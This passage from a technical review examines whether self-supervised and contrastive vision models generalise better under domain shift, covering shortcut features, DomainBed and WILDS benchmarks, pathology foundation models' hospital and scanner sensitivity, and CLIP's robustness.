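On the synthetic tests with the original head, all three types of method do no better than guessing (50% for photographs and 33% for shapes). On MNIST-CIFAR, retraining the head helps the self-supervised features a lot but the supervised ones hardly at all. The self-supervised encoders had kept information about the photographs that the original head did not use, while the supervised encoder had not kept it in a form that a linear head could use. Shift sensitivity on the photographs was 13.7 points for self-supervised features, 20.0 for auto-encoders and 47.6 for supervised features.

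This advantage depends on the misleading cue being perfectly correlated with the label. When Shi and colleagues weakened the correlation between colour and shape to 0.75 or less, retrained heads classified the shapes perfectly on both supervised and self-supervised features. The auto-encoders stayed at around 50% accuracy.

The differences were smaller on the real shifts. Self-supervised features were three points more accurate than supervised ones on the tumour patches, where the standard deviation between runs was one to two points. With the planted correlation, the lead grew to 7.5 points, but the methods varied widely. SimCLR reached 85.8% and BYOL only 74.8%, close to the supervised 73.4%.

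On the original FMoW, supervised features were the most accurate after the shift, at 35.6% against 29.6% for self-supervised ones. Their accuracy also fell further, with a shift sensitivity of 37.7 points against 9.1. Shi and colleagues count the smaller drop as an advantage, because a developer can then predict accuracy in a new region from accuracy in the old one. But the supervised model started from 73.3% and the self-supervised ones from an average of 38.7%, so a drop of 37.7 points would have left the self-supervised models at 1%. Self-supervised features overtook supervised ones only when the planted correlation was perfect, and then by 1.2 points.

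The self-supervised methods may have had too little training to do well here. Shi and colleagues followed the WILDS settings and used batches of 32 images, which give SimCLR only 62 negatives per anchor.

### The price of a retrained head

On the WILDS datasets, the retrained head learned from a labelled tenth of the original OOD test set. For the tumour data, that is several thousand patches from the new hospital, each diagnosed by a pathologist. Under domain generalisation, a developer has no labelled data from the new domain, so the first figure in each cell is the relevant one. By that figure, self-supervised features have a clear lead only on the tumour patches with the planted correlation (76.8% against 67.5%), where results also vary a lot between runs.

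The new labels need not come from the target domain. The head needs data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label, and a large training set often contains some exceptions to the shortcut, such as a few benign patches from the mostly malignant hospital. But the CdSprites results suggest that supervised features may also be good enough when there are exceptions. Self-supervised features have their biggest advantage when the training data contain no exceptions, in which case the developer has to collect and label new examples.

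A developer who has those labels could also add them to the supervised training set. Shi and colleagues trained every encoder on the original data only, so their results don't show whether self-supervised features would still do better in that case. Retraining a head takes little computation, and it also improved the supervised model by 5 to 7 points on the WILDS tests.

Target labels may not always be necessary. HaoChen and colleagues' class-average classifier beat an ordinary linear probe without using any, although its encoder had trained on unlabelled target images.

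### Shortcuts in the contrastive loss

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, proved that the InfoNCE loss does not by itself prevent an encoder from ignoring useful features. With a very large number of negatives, the loss splits into two parts:

(1/2τ) E‖f(x) − f(x⁺)‖² + E log E exp(f(x⁺)ᵀf(x⁻)/τ)

The first part of the contrastive loss is smallest when both views of an image get the same features, and the second is smallest when the features of different images spread evenly over a sphere. If colour and shape each vary evenly in this way, an encoder that represents only colour minimises both parts, and so does one that represents only shape. The loss is the same for both encoders, so which one training produces depends on whether colour or shape is easier to learn.

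In experiments, contrastive learning usually favoured the simpler feature. Robinson and colleagues trained 33 SimCLR encoders, with different settings, on images that vary in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower contrastive loss were better at predicting colour but worse at predicting shape and texture. Similarly, among seven encoders trained on photographs with handwritten digits pasted on top, those with a lower loss were better at recognising the digits but worse at recognising the photographed objects.

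A high temperature in the contrastive loss gave good colour features and poor shape and texture features, and a low temperature did the reverse. Robinson and colleagues explain this by showing that if the anchor, positive and negatives all share a feature, the best encoder ignores it. Hard negatives resemble the anchor in the features the encoder already uses, so they force it to learn other features at the expense of those. The same result may explain why DomCLP succeeds with negatives from the anchor's own domain.

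The proposed remedy, implicit feature modification, makes the comparison harder in whichever direction the encoder currently relies on, by subtracting a small number ε from the positive's similarity and adding ε to each negative's. For example, with InfoNCE at a temperature of 0.1, setting ε = 0.1 lowers the probability of the right match from 0.95 to 0.72 and raises the loss from about 0.05 to 0.33. Training on the average of the ordinary and modified losses improved the colour, shape and texture features together. On ordinary photographs from a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy rose only slightly, from 80.4% to 81.1%, and that test involved no change of domain.

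Shi and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about self-supervised learning than Robinson and colleagues did. They attribute the difference to the linear head, which Robinson and colleagues did not retrain on OOD data. This explanation is doubtful because Robinson and colleagues sampled colour, shape and texture independently and chose the digits at random, so their data contained no correlation for the head to exploit. The conclusions more likely differ because Robinson and colleagues compared contrastive encoders with each other, while Shi and colleagues compared them with supervised ones. SimCLR's 85.8% accuracy at telling cars from aeroplanes is consistent with some loss of information, but the supervised features had lost much more.

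### Similar errors and the role of augmentation

*On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2020) compares the mistakes of eight contrastive networks and 24 supervised ones on distorted images that people had also classified. All the networks were convolutional and trained on ImageNet, and the contrastive ones had a linear classifier on top.

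Most contrastive networks were no more robust to the distortions than the supervised ones. Contrastive and supervised networks also tended to misclassify the same images, about as consistently as two supervised networks do, whereas people made different errors. When an image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, most networks of both kinds classified it by texture.

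SimCLR was a partial exception. It was much more robust to random noise, low contrast and the removal of coarse image structure. Only 58% to 61% of its decisions followed texture, although the supervised network Inception-V3 matched this at 60.7%. Geirhos and colleagues left open whether these results came from SimCLR's training objective or its strong augmentations.

Later work on a less visible shortcut suggests that augmentations matter a lot. Cameras and image compression leave faint traces in the pixels, and Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, found that these traces correlate with what an image shows. For example, photographs captioned as football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. Stojnić and colleagues tested whether networks exploit this by recompressing ImageNet so that each class tended to have its own JPEG settings.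 The stronger they made the link between class and settings, the more a supervised network relied on compression traces and the less accurate it was on the original test images.

A network trained without labels or captions has no class label to connect with these traces. DINOv2, a large self-supervised model, is among the least sensitive to them. But when Stojnić and colleagues added three of DINOv2's augmentations (colour changes, blur and conversion to greyscale) to supervised training, sensitivity also fell by a large factor. Supervised networks may therefore be able to gain much of the apparent benefit of training without labels. Without augmentation to remove the traces, a contrastive encoder could also use them to match two crops of one photograph, since both come from the same camera.

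### Misleading cues within a batch

*Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling* (2023) points out that correlations in the data can mislead a network even when it trains without labels. If two attributes usually occur together, such as old age and disease in medical images, the network can lower its loss by learning only the easier one.

Qiang, Wang and colleagues develop this into a causal analysis in *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning* (ICML 2025). They treat each training batch as a small classification problem, in which each image (the anchor) is its own class and its altered copy is the example to classify. The altered copy depends on the anchor and on a hidden variable s, such as background or style, that is irrelevant to the later task. Style can help match an image to its altered copy, as it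 does for SimCLR when a batch mixes domains. In a simplified statistical model, they show that the best encoder uses s when s correlates with the anchor and the images are hard to tell apart.

Their remedy changes which images go into a batch:

1. Train a separate model, similar to a variational auto-encoder (an auto-encoder that learns a probability distribution over its short vectors), to estimate s for each image.
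2. For each image, calculate how probable every anchor in the dataset would be given that value of s.
3. Pick one image at random and fill the batch with the images whose probabilities are most similar.

If the match is exact, the encoder can't use s to tell which anchor a copy belongs to, so it has to use other information. The method resembles taking negatives from the anchor's own domain, but it needs no domain labels.

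Qiang and colleagues prove that an encoder trained on perfectly matched batches has the lowest possible worst-case loss across environments. The proof shows that such an encoder never does worse than guessing, but it relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that any encoder that uses s does worse than guessing in at least one environment. It also assumes the form of the hidden variable's distribution, so the extra model is not guaranteed to find the real background or style.

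| Test on shifted data | SimCLR (%) | With new batches (%) | Other method (%) | With new batches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, paintings unseen | 74.3 | 79.2 | BYOL 64.5 | 70.8 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 19.2 | 24.9 | MAE 17.6 | 22.1 |
| Coloured digits | 12.7 | 23.5 | MAE 15.1 | 24.9 |

The Waterbirds task is to classify birds as water birds or land birds, and most training images show the bird against the matching background. A worst-group accuracy below 25% on this two-way choice means that the background still misleads the classifier on most images in that group, even with the new batches. The coloured digits have ten classes, so guessing would score about 10%.

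These tests show that self-supervised methods pick up misleading cues, but they include no supervised baseline, so we can't tell whether labelled training does so more or less. Part of the gain may also have little to do with shortcuts, because the new batches raised SimCLR's ordinary ImageNet accuracy from 70.5% to 73.7%.

By the paper's estimate, the computation needed to sample each batch grows with the square of the number of training images. For ImageNet's 1.2 million images, that square is more than 1.4 trillion. A developer could reduce the computation by calculating the probabilities once and reusing them.

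### Vision transformers

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks, and architecture can affect the result. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025), vision transformers relied on planted shortcuts more than convolutional networks did on four small datasets. A fair comparison of training methods therefore has to keep the architecture fixed.

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, compared three versions of one transformer, ViT-B/16, trained with labels, with DINO and as a masked autoencoder. They removed the 196 patches of each ImageNet image one at a time and measured how much the model's confidence in the right class fell. They then divided the average effect of patches outside the human-drawn box around the object by the average effect of those inside. A ratio of 1 means that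 a patch of the surroundings matters as much, on average, as a patch inside the box.

On the 26,317 images that all three models classified correctly, the ratio was 0.33 for DINO, 0.54 for the supervised model and 0.61 for the masked autoencoder. On the images that at least one model got wrong, the ratios were much closer, at 0.44, 0.51 and 0.49 respectively. DINO therefore relied least on the surroundings, but the masked autoencoder had no consistent advantage over the supervised model. This counts against the idea that describing the input more fully is enough to avoid shortcuts, since a model that reconstructs whole images also has to learn their backgrounds. The boxes are only a rough guide because surroundings can be legitimate evidence. Kang and colleagues also measured reliance on surroundings without changing the domain.

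*A²* (2026) reports a test of frozen DINOv2 features in which the background was a perfect shortcut during training. Every training cat was indoors and every training dog outdoors, and the test images reversed this. A linear classifier's worst-group accuracy rose with model size from 56.0% (21 million parameters) to 68.2% (86 million) and 79.2% (300 million), then fell to 76.8% for the largest model (1.1 billion).

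Retraining the last layer did not help, unlike in the experiments of Shi and colleagues. A method that does this with group labels scored 54.5%, 65.9% and 70.4% on the three smaller models, no better than the plain classifier on any of them. With the smallest model, adding crops around the regions the network attends to raised the retrained classifier's score from 54.5% to 67.7%.

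## Do the gains hold up against a well-tuned baseline and on real-world shifts?

By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty methods for domain generalisation, many of which reported gains over ERM. The papers used different networks, augmentations and tuning, so it was hard to tell how much of each gain came from the method itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare the methods under the same conditions.

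### The DomainBed protocol

DomainBed does the following for each combination of method, dataset and left-out domain.

1. Split the images of each domain 80/20. The larger part is for training and final testing, and the smaller part is for choosing settings.
2. Draw 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the weight of any extra loss, and train a network with each.
3. Pick one of the 20 settings by a rule fixed in advance, and measure accuracy on the left-out domain.
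4. Repeat everything three times with new random settings, starting weights and splits.

ERM got the same 20 tuning attempts and the same augmentations as the other methods. Every method started from the same ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, except on the handwritten digits. The full study covered 14 methods and seven datasets and involved training 58,000 networks.

ERM averaged 66.6% accuracy over the seven datasets. The best method was CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of the features across domains, with 67.5%. The other twelve scored between 63.3% and 67.2%, and none of the improvements over ERM was statistically significant. ERM also did well against earlier published results, averaging 81.9% over four benchmarks, compared with 81.6% for the best published result on each. The exception was PACS, where RSC had a published score of 87.8% against 85.5% for ERM. When Gulrajani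 and Lopez-Paz ran RSC themselves, it scored 85.2%.

None of the study's 14 methods uses a pretext task or a contrastive objective, so it tested the field's usual methods rather than self-supervision. SelfReg, which Kim and colleagues tested on the same software a year later, also gained less than one point on average. Many of the 14 methods also turn into ERM when the weight of their extra loss is close to zero, so a careful search can hardly make them worse than ERM, which makes a tie more likely.

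### Choosing settings without target data

A developer who trains JiGen on photos, paintings and cartoons for use on sketches has to choose the weight of its puzzle loss. Many weights may give about the same accuracy on held-back images from the three training domains, and that accuracy is a poor guide to which weight helps on sketches. The developer could choose the weight by testing on sketches, but sketches would then no longer be an unseen domain.

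Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for making the choice:

- **Training-domain validation** picks the settings with the highest accuracy on held-back images from the training domains. It assumes that the new domain resembles them.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains without one of the training domains, tests on it, and repeats this for each of them. It then retrains on all the training domains with the settings that did best on average. It assumes that the new domain differs from the training domains in the way they differ from each other.
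- **Oracle selection** uses labelled images from the test domain, so it serves only for comparison.

| Selection rule | ERM, seven datasets (%) | CORAL, seven datasets (%) | ERM, PACS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 66.6 | 67.5 | 85.5 |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 63.2 | 65.0 | 83.0 |
| Oracle selection | 68.7 | 69.2 | 86.7 |

On PACS, changing only the model-selection rule moves ERM's accuracy by up to 3.7 points. The seven-dataset averages exaggerate the rule's effect because they include coloured digits, where ERM's accuracy depends heavily on the rule. Without that dataset, ERM's averages under the three rules still differ, at 69.1%, 67.6% and 70.5%.

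The paper states that no method beat ERM by more than one point under any of the rules, but in its results CORAL leads ERM by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out validation.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that oracle selection, which uses test-domain data to choose settings, raised average accuracy by 0.1 to 1.3 points on two large datasets. The benefit shrank by 35% to 79% when the same settings were used for three test domains at once. They also point out that training-domain validation can still leak information about the test domain, because researchers may have narrowed the range of settings after seeing earlier test results.

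### What a gain of one or two points is worth

DomainBed tested ERM with ResNet-18, the network that Carlucci and colleagues and Bucci and colleagues used for their jigsaw experiments. ERM scored 79.1% on PACS with augmentation and 79.6% without, and 60.0% and 61.0% on Office-Home. JiGen's 80.51% on PACS is about one point better than ERM, and the jigsaw's 61.20% on Office-Home is 0.2 to 1.2 points better. Rotation beats ERM by 2.3 to 2.8 points on PACS and 2.5 to 3.5 on Office-Home. These comparisons are rough because the experiments used different rules for choosing settings. Rotation's gain looks too large to come only from a weak baseline, while the jigsaw's is within the range that tuning can produce.

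Replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 raised ERM's accuracy by almost four points on average, more than either puzzle added. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that a pre-trained network's accuracy in new domains depends mainly on its ImageNet accuracy.

Baselines also still vary between papers. ERM scores 85.5% on PACS in DomainBed, 84.2% in a 2025 table by Wei and colleagues, and 83.8% in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026). A new method's reported gain could be 1.7 points larger if it were compared with the lowest of these figures instead of the highest.

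### Starting from self-supervised weights

Yu and colleagues think that starting from weights trained on ImageNet's labels leaks information about the test domains, since some of them consist of photographs that look like ImageNet's. They compared linear probes with fine-tuned networks on Office-Home:

| Network | Pre-training | Linear probe (%) | Fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 67.9 | 65.5 |
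| ResNet-50 | MoCo-v2 | 43.4 | 57.3 |
| ResNet-50 | SimCLR | 11.8 | 34.2 |
| ResNet-50 | SimCLR-v2 | 7.5 | 53.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | Supervised | 74.1 | 73.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | MoCo-v3 | 61.0 | 68.0 |

With supervised weights, training only the last layer beat training the whole network, so most of the accuracy must have come from the pre-training rather than from the Office-Home domains. With self-supervised weights, training the whole network did better. Yu and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare domain-generalisation methods from self-supervised weights, because these leak less.

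For a developer who only wants accuracy, supervised weights were the better choice. After fine-tuning, they beat the best self-supervised weights by 8.2 points with ResNet-50 and 5.5 points with the vision transformer. The gap was smaller on PACS and VLCS. In the study's leaderboards, ERM with ResNet-50 scored 84.1% on PACS starting from MoCo-v2 weights and 85.5% from supervised ones. On VLCS, the scores were 76.9% and 77.5%. SimCLR scored so low that the training settings probably didn't suit its features, so its results are weak evidence about SimCLR itself.

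The ranking of the methods also changed with the starting weights. When the ResNet-50 started from MoCo-v2 weights, RSC rose from seventh to second of ten methods, and Fishr, a newer method, fell from third to eighth. SWAD, the weight-averaging method, came first in every leaderboard.

### Contrastive methods on DomainBed since 2020

In the comparison by Wei and colleagues, DCCL's lead over ERM is too large for tuning to explain. But MIRO, a method that has no contrastive objective and only keeps the features close to those of the pre-trained network, comes within 0.7 points of DCCL on PACS and 1.1 on Office-Home.

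DCCL's lead over its closest rival grows from about one point to about four as labels become scarce. With 10% of the Office-Home labels, ERM scored 50.2%, MIRO 61.4% and DCCL 64.8%. With 5%, the scores were 41.2%, 53.2% and 57.5%.

Other gains are hard to compare across papers. *Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) adds a self-supervised contrastive phase to SelfReg and runs it in DomainBed. That phase uses a fifth of the images from all four PACS domains, including the test domain, so the experiment measures domain adaptation rather than domain generalisation. The paper also averages the highest accuracy from each of five runs instead of the final accuracy.

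A method's lead may also depend on freezing the network. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) presents a specialised method that beats ERM by 2.1 points on PACS, 4.2 on VLCS and 3.1 on Office-Home when the encoder is frozen. With a fine-tuned ResNet-18 and photos as the test domain, the method scored 95.0% and ERM 95.1%. ERM already scores so high on photos that this result doesn't prove the gains would disappear on sketches too.

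### Real shifts: WILDS 2.0

In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) tested methods on shifts that occur in real use. They added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten WILDS datasets. These examples came from the training domains, the target domain or additional domains with no labels, depending on what a developer could realistically collect.

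The study pre-trained image networks with SwAV on unlabelled images, then fine-tuned them on the labelled training domains. For text, it took a language model that had already learned to fill in masked words and continued this training on unlabelled reviews or comments. The baseline, ERM, used no unlabelled data but had the same augmentations as SwAV on the image tasks below. Settings were chosen using labelled data from a further domain that was in neither the training nor the test set. The whole study took more than 600 experiments and 7,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia V100s.

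The table gives the results on the target data, with the standard deviation across three to ten training runs in brackets.

| Task | Score | Source of unlabelled data | ERM | Self-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour patches | Accuracy (%) | New hospital | 82.0 (7.4) | 91.4 (2.0) |
| Satellite land use | Accuracy in the worst region (%) | Target years | 34.8 (1.5) | 36.3 (1.0) |
| Animals in camera traps | Macro F1 (%) | Other cameras | 32.2 (1.2) | 29.0 (2.0) |
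| Poverty from satellite images | Correlation, worse of urban and rural | Target countries | 0.49 (0.06) | 0.45 (0.05) |
| Toxic comments | Accuracy in the worst group (%) | Other comments | 66.6 (1.6) | 65.7 (2.3) |
| Product reviews | Accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile (%) | Target users | 54.2 (0.8) | 53.9 (0.7) |

F1 combines the share of a model's detections that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Macro F1 averages F1 scores over all species, so rare species count as much as common ones.

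Tumour detection is the only clear success. SwAV raised accuracy by 9.4 points at the new hospital but by only 1.7 points at the hospitals in the training data, so most of the benefit was specific to the shift. Results also varied much less between runs. On satellite land use, the gain of 1.5 points is hardly larger than the spread between runs. If each method had three runs, the difference would have a standard error of about one point. SwAV also gained 1.2 points on familiar data, so it made the model slightly better on both familiar and shifted data rather than more robust.

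Both gains came where pre-training included unlabelled images from the target domain. The camera-trap model was pre-trained on about 819,000 unlabelled images from 3,215 other cameras, but none from the test cameras, and it did worse than ERM. This fits Shen and colleagues' theory that contrastive learning needs target images to connect the domains. Target images aren't enough on their own, though, because SwAV was pre-trained on images from the test countries in the poverty data and still did no better than ERM.

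#### Augmentation

Sagawa and colleagues argue that the successful methods depend heavily on augmentation. ERM scored 70.8% on the tumour patches without augmentation and 82.0% with it. One of the augmentations was a random colour change, which imitates staining differences between hospitals. SwAV can use the same colour changes to learn features that ignore the stain.

No such augmentation was available for most of the other tasks. The poverty images have seven spectral channels instead of the usual three, and standard augmentations did not change ERM's score on them. Sagawa and colleagues did not run SwAV on the task of locating wheat heads in photographs of fields, because a crop can remove objects whose positions are part of the label. They also used no augmentation for text or molecules.

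They give a different reason for the text results. The language model's original training data was probably similar to online comments and reviews, so more training of the same kind added little. Both text tasks also measure accuracy on small groups or unusual users, which is a different problem from moving to a new kind of text.

#### The gap to full labelling

For two tasks, Sagawa and colleagues had the true labels of the supposedly unlabelled images, so they could train ERM on everything. On satellite land use, this reached 58.7%, compared with 34.8% for ordinary ERM and 36.3% for SwAV. On the camera traps, it reached 44.0%, compared with 32.2% for ordinary ERM and 29.0% for SwAV. The images thus contain much more useful information than self-supervised training extracted, although some of it may be impossible to extract without labels.

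Noisy Student, which trains a model on the predictions of an earlier one, did slightly better than SwAV on satellite land use (37.8%) but worse on tumours (86.7%).

Sagawa and colleagues also tested their methods on a standard benchmark shift, from DomainNet photos to sketches, and all but one beat ERM. The code evidently worked, so a method's success on photos and sketches is a poor predictor of success on satellite images or camera traps.

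### Medical images

Medical imaging has many unlabelled scans but few expert labels, and *Self-supervised learning methods and applications in medical imaging analysis*, a survey of 40 studies, gives this shortage of labels as the main reason for using self-supervision. Studies that aim to save labels don't necessarily test on another hospital's images, so a good result in this field is often not evidence of OOD generalisation.

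*Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) tests its method, REMEDIS, in both familiar and new clinical settings. REMEDIS takes a network pretrained on labelled ordinary photographs, trains it further with contrastive learning on unlabelled medical images, and then fine-tunes it on labelled ones. The two comparison methods skip the contrastive step, with one starting from ImageNet and the other from JFT, Google's much larger collection of labelled photographs.

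The table shows results for three of the tasks in a new clinical setting, with no labels from it. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Task | Score | Supervised, ImageNet | Supervised, JFT | REMEDIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions | Top-3 accuracy | 0.738 | 0.755 | 0.763 |
| Diabetic eye disease | AUC | 0.685 | 0.718 | 0.731 |
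| Chest X-rays | AUC | 0.786 | 0.785 | 0.798 |

REMEDIS gained 0.008 to 0.013 over the JFT network in new settings. Its gains on familiar data were similar, at 0.003 to 0.017, so on these tasks it improved the model overall rather than making it more resistant to shift. The gain was far larger for detecting metastases in tissue slides, where AUC in the new setting was 0.757 with the ImageNet network and 0.876 with REMEDIS.

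REMEDIS did not remove the need for local labels. When the plain ImageNet network was retrained with all the available labels from the new setting, it beat REMEDIS without such labels on all four tasks, scoring 0.839 against 0.763 on skin conditions. With the same labels, REMEDIS was again the best method (0.864), and its lead over the ImageNet network on diabetic eye disease grew to 0.055.

#### A DomainBed for pathology

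*Benchmarking Domain Generalization Algorithms in Computational Pathology* (Zamanitajeddin, Jahanifar and colleagues, 2024) extended DomainBed to 30 methods and three tasks on tissue images. Its self-supervised entry was ERM starting from a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels on 19 million patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumour samples. Another entry was stain augmentation, which randomly changes the strength of the stains in each image. The table gives F1 scores.

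| Method | Tumour patches, five hospitals (%) | Dividing cells, human and dog tumours (%) | Tumours in four organs (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised pre-training | 95.2 | 76.1 | 91.7 | 87.7 |
| Stain augmentation | 96.1 | 76.0 | 87.3 | 86.5 |
| SelfReg | 94.3 | 74.6 | 85.2 | 84.7 |
| ERM | 95.4 | 74.7 | 77.6 | 82.6 |

Self-supervised pre-training came first overall, but almost all of its lead comes from the four-organ task. That task's images come from TCGA, the same source as the slides used to pre-train the encoder. Zamanitajeddin and colleagues themselves call this comparison unfair and closer to domain adaptation. On the other two tasks, self-supervised pre-training averages 85.7%, ERM 85.1% and stain augmentation 86.1%.

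ERM's low score on the four organs is also suspicious. ERM reached 87.3% when trained on only 3% of the same data, about ten points higher than when trained on all of it. Each method was tried with only three random combinations of settings, instead of DomainBed's 20, so an unlucky draw may have lowered ERM's score.

With fewer labels, the results on these two tasks were mixed. On 1% of the hospital patches, self-supervised pre-training scored 93.2% and ERM 85.8%, although ERM had been slightly ahead on the full set. On a 30% sample of the dividing cells, the hardest of the tasks, pre-training scored 71.1% and ERM 72.6%.

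ERM reached 95.4% on the hospital patches in the study by Zamanitajeddin and colleagues, far above its 82.0% in the study by Sagawa and colleagues, which used the same collection. Zamanitajeddin and colleagues trained on four of the five hospitals, tested on the fifth, and averaged the results after each hospital had been left out in turn. Sagawa and colleagues followed the WILDS protocol, which uses three hospitals for training and always the same one for testing. The 9.4-point gain from SwAV therefore partly reflects a hard test hospital, and a developer with data from more hospitals might gain less.

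#### Hospitals and scanners in recent pathology models

The hospital traces in recent pathology encoders' features also lead to wrong diagnoses. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* found that when a classifier built on such features gets the cancer type wrong, the cause is often that the encoder gives similar features to other tissue from the same medical centre. The paper's robustness index measures how far biology outweighs the medical centre in the features. Only one of the ten models in the paper, Virchow2, scored above 1, the point at which biology starts to dominate, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025).

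*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also summarises a later evaluation of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues. The models' scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and none was fully robust. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.692). Accuracy still dropped between centres when the stain in the images and the hospital effect in the features were both corrected.

More pre-training data may not help as much with changes of scanner. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a study that scanned the same slides on different devices. The models' AUC hardly changed, but their calibration did, so a predicted probability of 70%, for example, no longer corresponded to the same share of true cases. A hospital that acts on every prediction above a fixed threshold would then flag a different number of patients after buying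 a new scanner, and a test of AUC alone would miss the problem. Neither model size nor the amount of pre-training data reliably predicted how robust a model was to the change. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, also found that these models give different outputs for the same tissue on different scanners.

Several groups now use contrastive objectives to fix the problem after pre-training. Carloni and colleagues add a contrastive loss while fine-tuning a model for a particular task. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* needs no diagnostic labels. It treats images of the same spot of tissue from different scanners and stains as positive pairs, and trains small add-on modules instead of the whole encoder. These pairs link domains directly, which ordinary augmentation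 can only imitate, but they require staining and scanning the same tissue several times.

The results so far are encouraging. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), the company Waiv fine-tuned ten pathology models and raised their average robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87. Every model became more robust and did better on three collections of downstream tasks. The paper reports a 43% improvement on those tasks, but this figure is based on how the models rank against each other, so it doesn't measure how many more diagnoses would be right.

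## Does training on web-scale data remove the problem?

A pathology laboratory can list the hospitals whose slides were used to train its model, but nobody can make a comparable list for a model trained on hundreds of millions of web images. Those images include photographs, sketches, paintings and cartoons, so few visual styles may be new to such a model. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, lost much less accuracy under domain shift than earlier networks, and researchers have argued about the reason ever since.

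### Matching images with captions

CLIP has a contrastive objective, but its positive pairs are images and their captions instead of two crops of one image. One encoder turns images into features and another does the same for text. For a batch of N image-caption pairs, with u_i the features of image i and v_i those of its caption, the loss is

L = −(1/2N) Σ_i [ log( exp(sim(u_i, v_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(sim(u_i, v_j)/τ) ) + log( exp(sim(u_i, v_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(sim(u_j, v_i)/τ) ) ]

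This loss is InfoNCE in both directions. One term rewards picking the right caption for an image from the N in the batch, and the other rewards picking the right image for a caption. A developer can then classify an image without any labelled training images by encoding a phrase such as "a photo of a giraffe" for every class and choosing the class whose phrase is most similar to the image.

People wrote the captions, so researchers usually call training on them weak supervision rather than self-supervision. Captions can link domains in a way that crops can't. If a photograph and a drawing both have "giraffe" in their captions, the loss pulls both towards similar text features. But if a caption also contains "drawing", the loss favours image features that keep the style.

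The original CLIP model learned from 400 million images. Its drop on ImageNetV2 was about half the usual size, and its lead over ordinary ImageNet models was much larger on sketches. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) reports that a small version of CLIP scores 63.4% on ImageNet and 42.3% on ImageNet-Sketch. The trend for ordinary ImageNet models predicts only about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, even for a model that reaches 68% on ImageNet.

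### Five candidate causes

Fang and colleagues considered five explanations: the size of the training set, which images it contains, the captions used in training, the text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss. Earlier work had made size an unlikely explanation, because training on a random part of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy but leaves its effective robustness unchanged.

ImageNet-Captions pairs 463,622 of ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled training images with the titles, descriptions and tags that Flickr users originally wrote for them, which makes it possible to test the effect of captions. A CLIP model was trained on the images and text, and an ordinary classifier with the same image encoder was trained on the images and labels. Both followed the same trend on most of the shifted tests, far below the original CLIP. Starting the CLIP model from OpenAI's trained text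 encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

The models in this experiment were weak, and the CLIP version reached only 31.5% on ImageNet. The next experiment therefore used YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP does become more robust.

1. Pre-train an encoder with SimCLR on the images alone.
2. Search the captions for the names of ImageNet classes, and keep the 1.7 million images whose text names exactly one class.
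3. Fine-tune the encoder on those images, with the class names as labels.

This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two had similar effective robustness. The experiment removes the language model, but the labels still come from captions. SimCLR's contribution is also unclear, because a classifier trained from scratch on the 1.7 million images was too inaccurate for a fair comparison.

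Over a hundred variations of the test-time prompts changed effective robustness only by lowering accuracy, as mixing in random guesses would. The contrastive loss did not explain the gains either, since SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, all pre-trained on ImageNet, had little or no effective robustness. An encoder pre-trained on ImageNet without labels thus behaves much like a supervised network under these shifts.

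Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution was responsible, and that captions help mainly by making it easy to collect varied images without labelling them. This leaves open whether training on a wide range of photographs teaches features that also work on sketches, or whether the model does well on sketches because it trained on sketches.

### Removing near-duplicates of the test images

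Mayilvahanan and colleagues first tested the simplest form of the second possibility, that the training data contain the test images or something very close to them. LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million captioned web images, contained near-copies of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's own training set contained near-copies of 0.04%. A CLIP model trained on LAION was also more accurate on sketches that were more similar to its training images. It recognised 35% of the test sketches with no close counterpart in the training data and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

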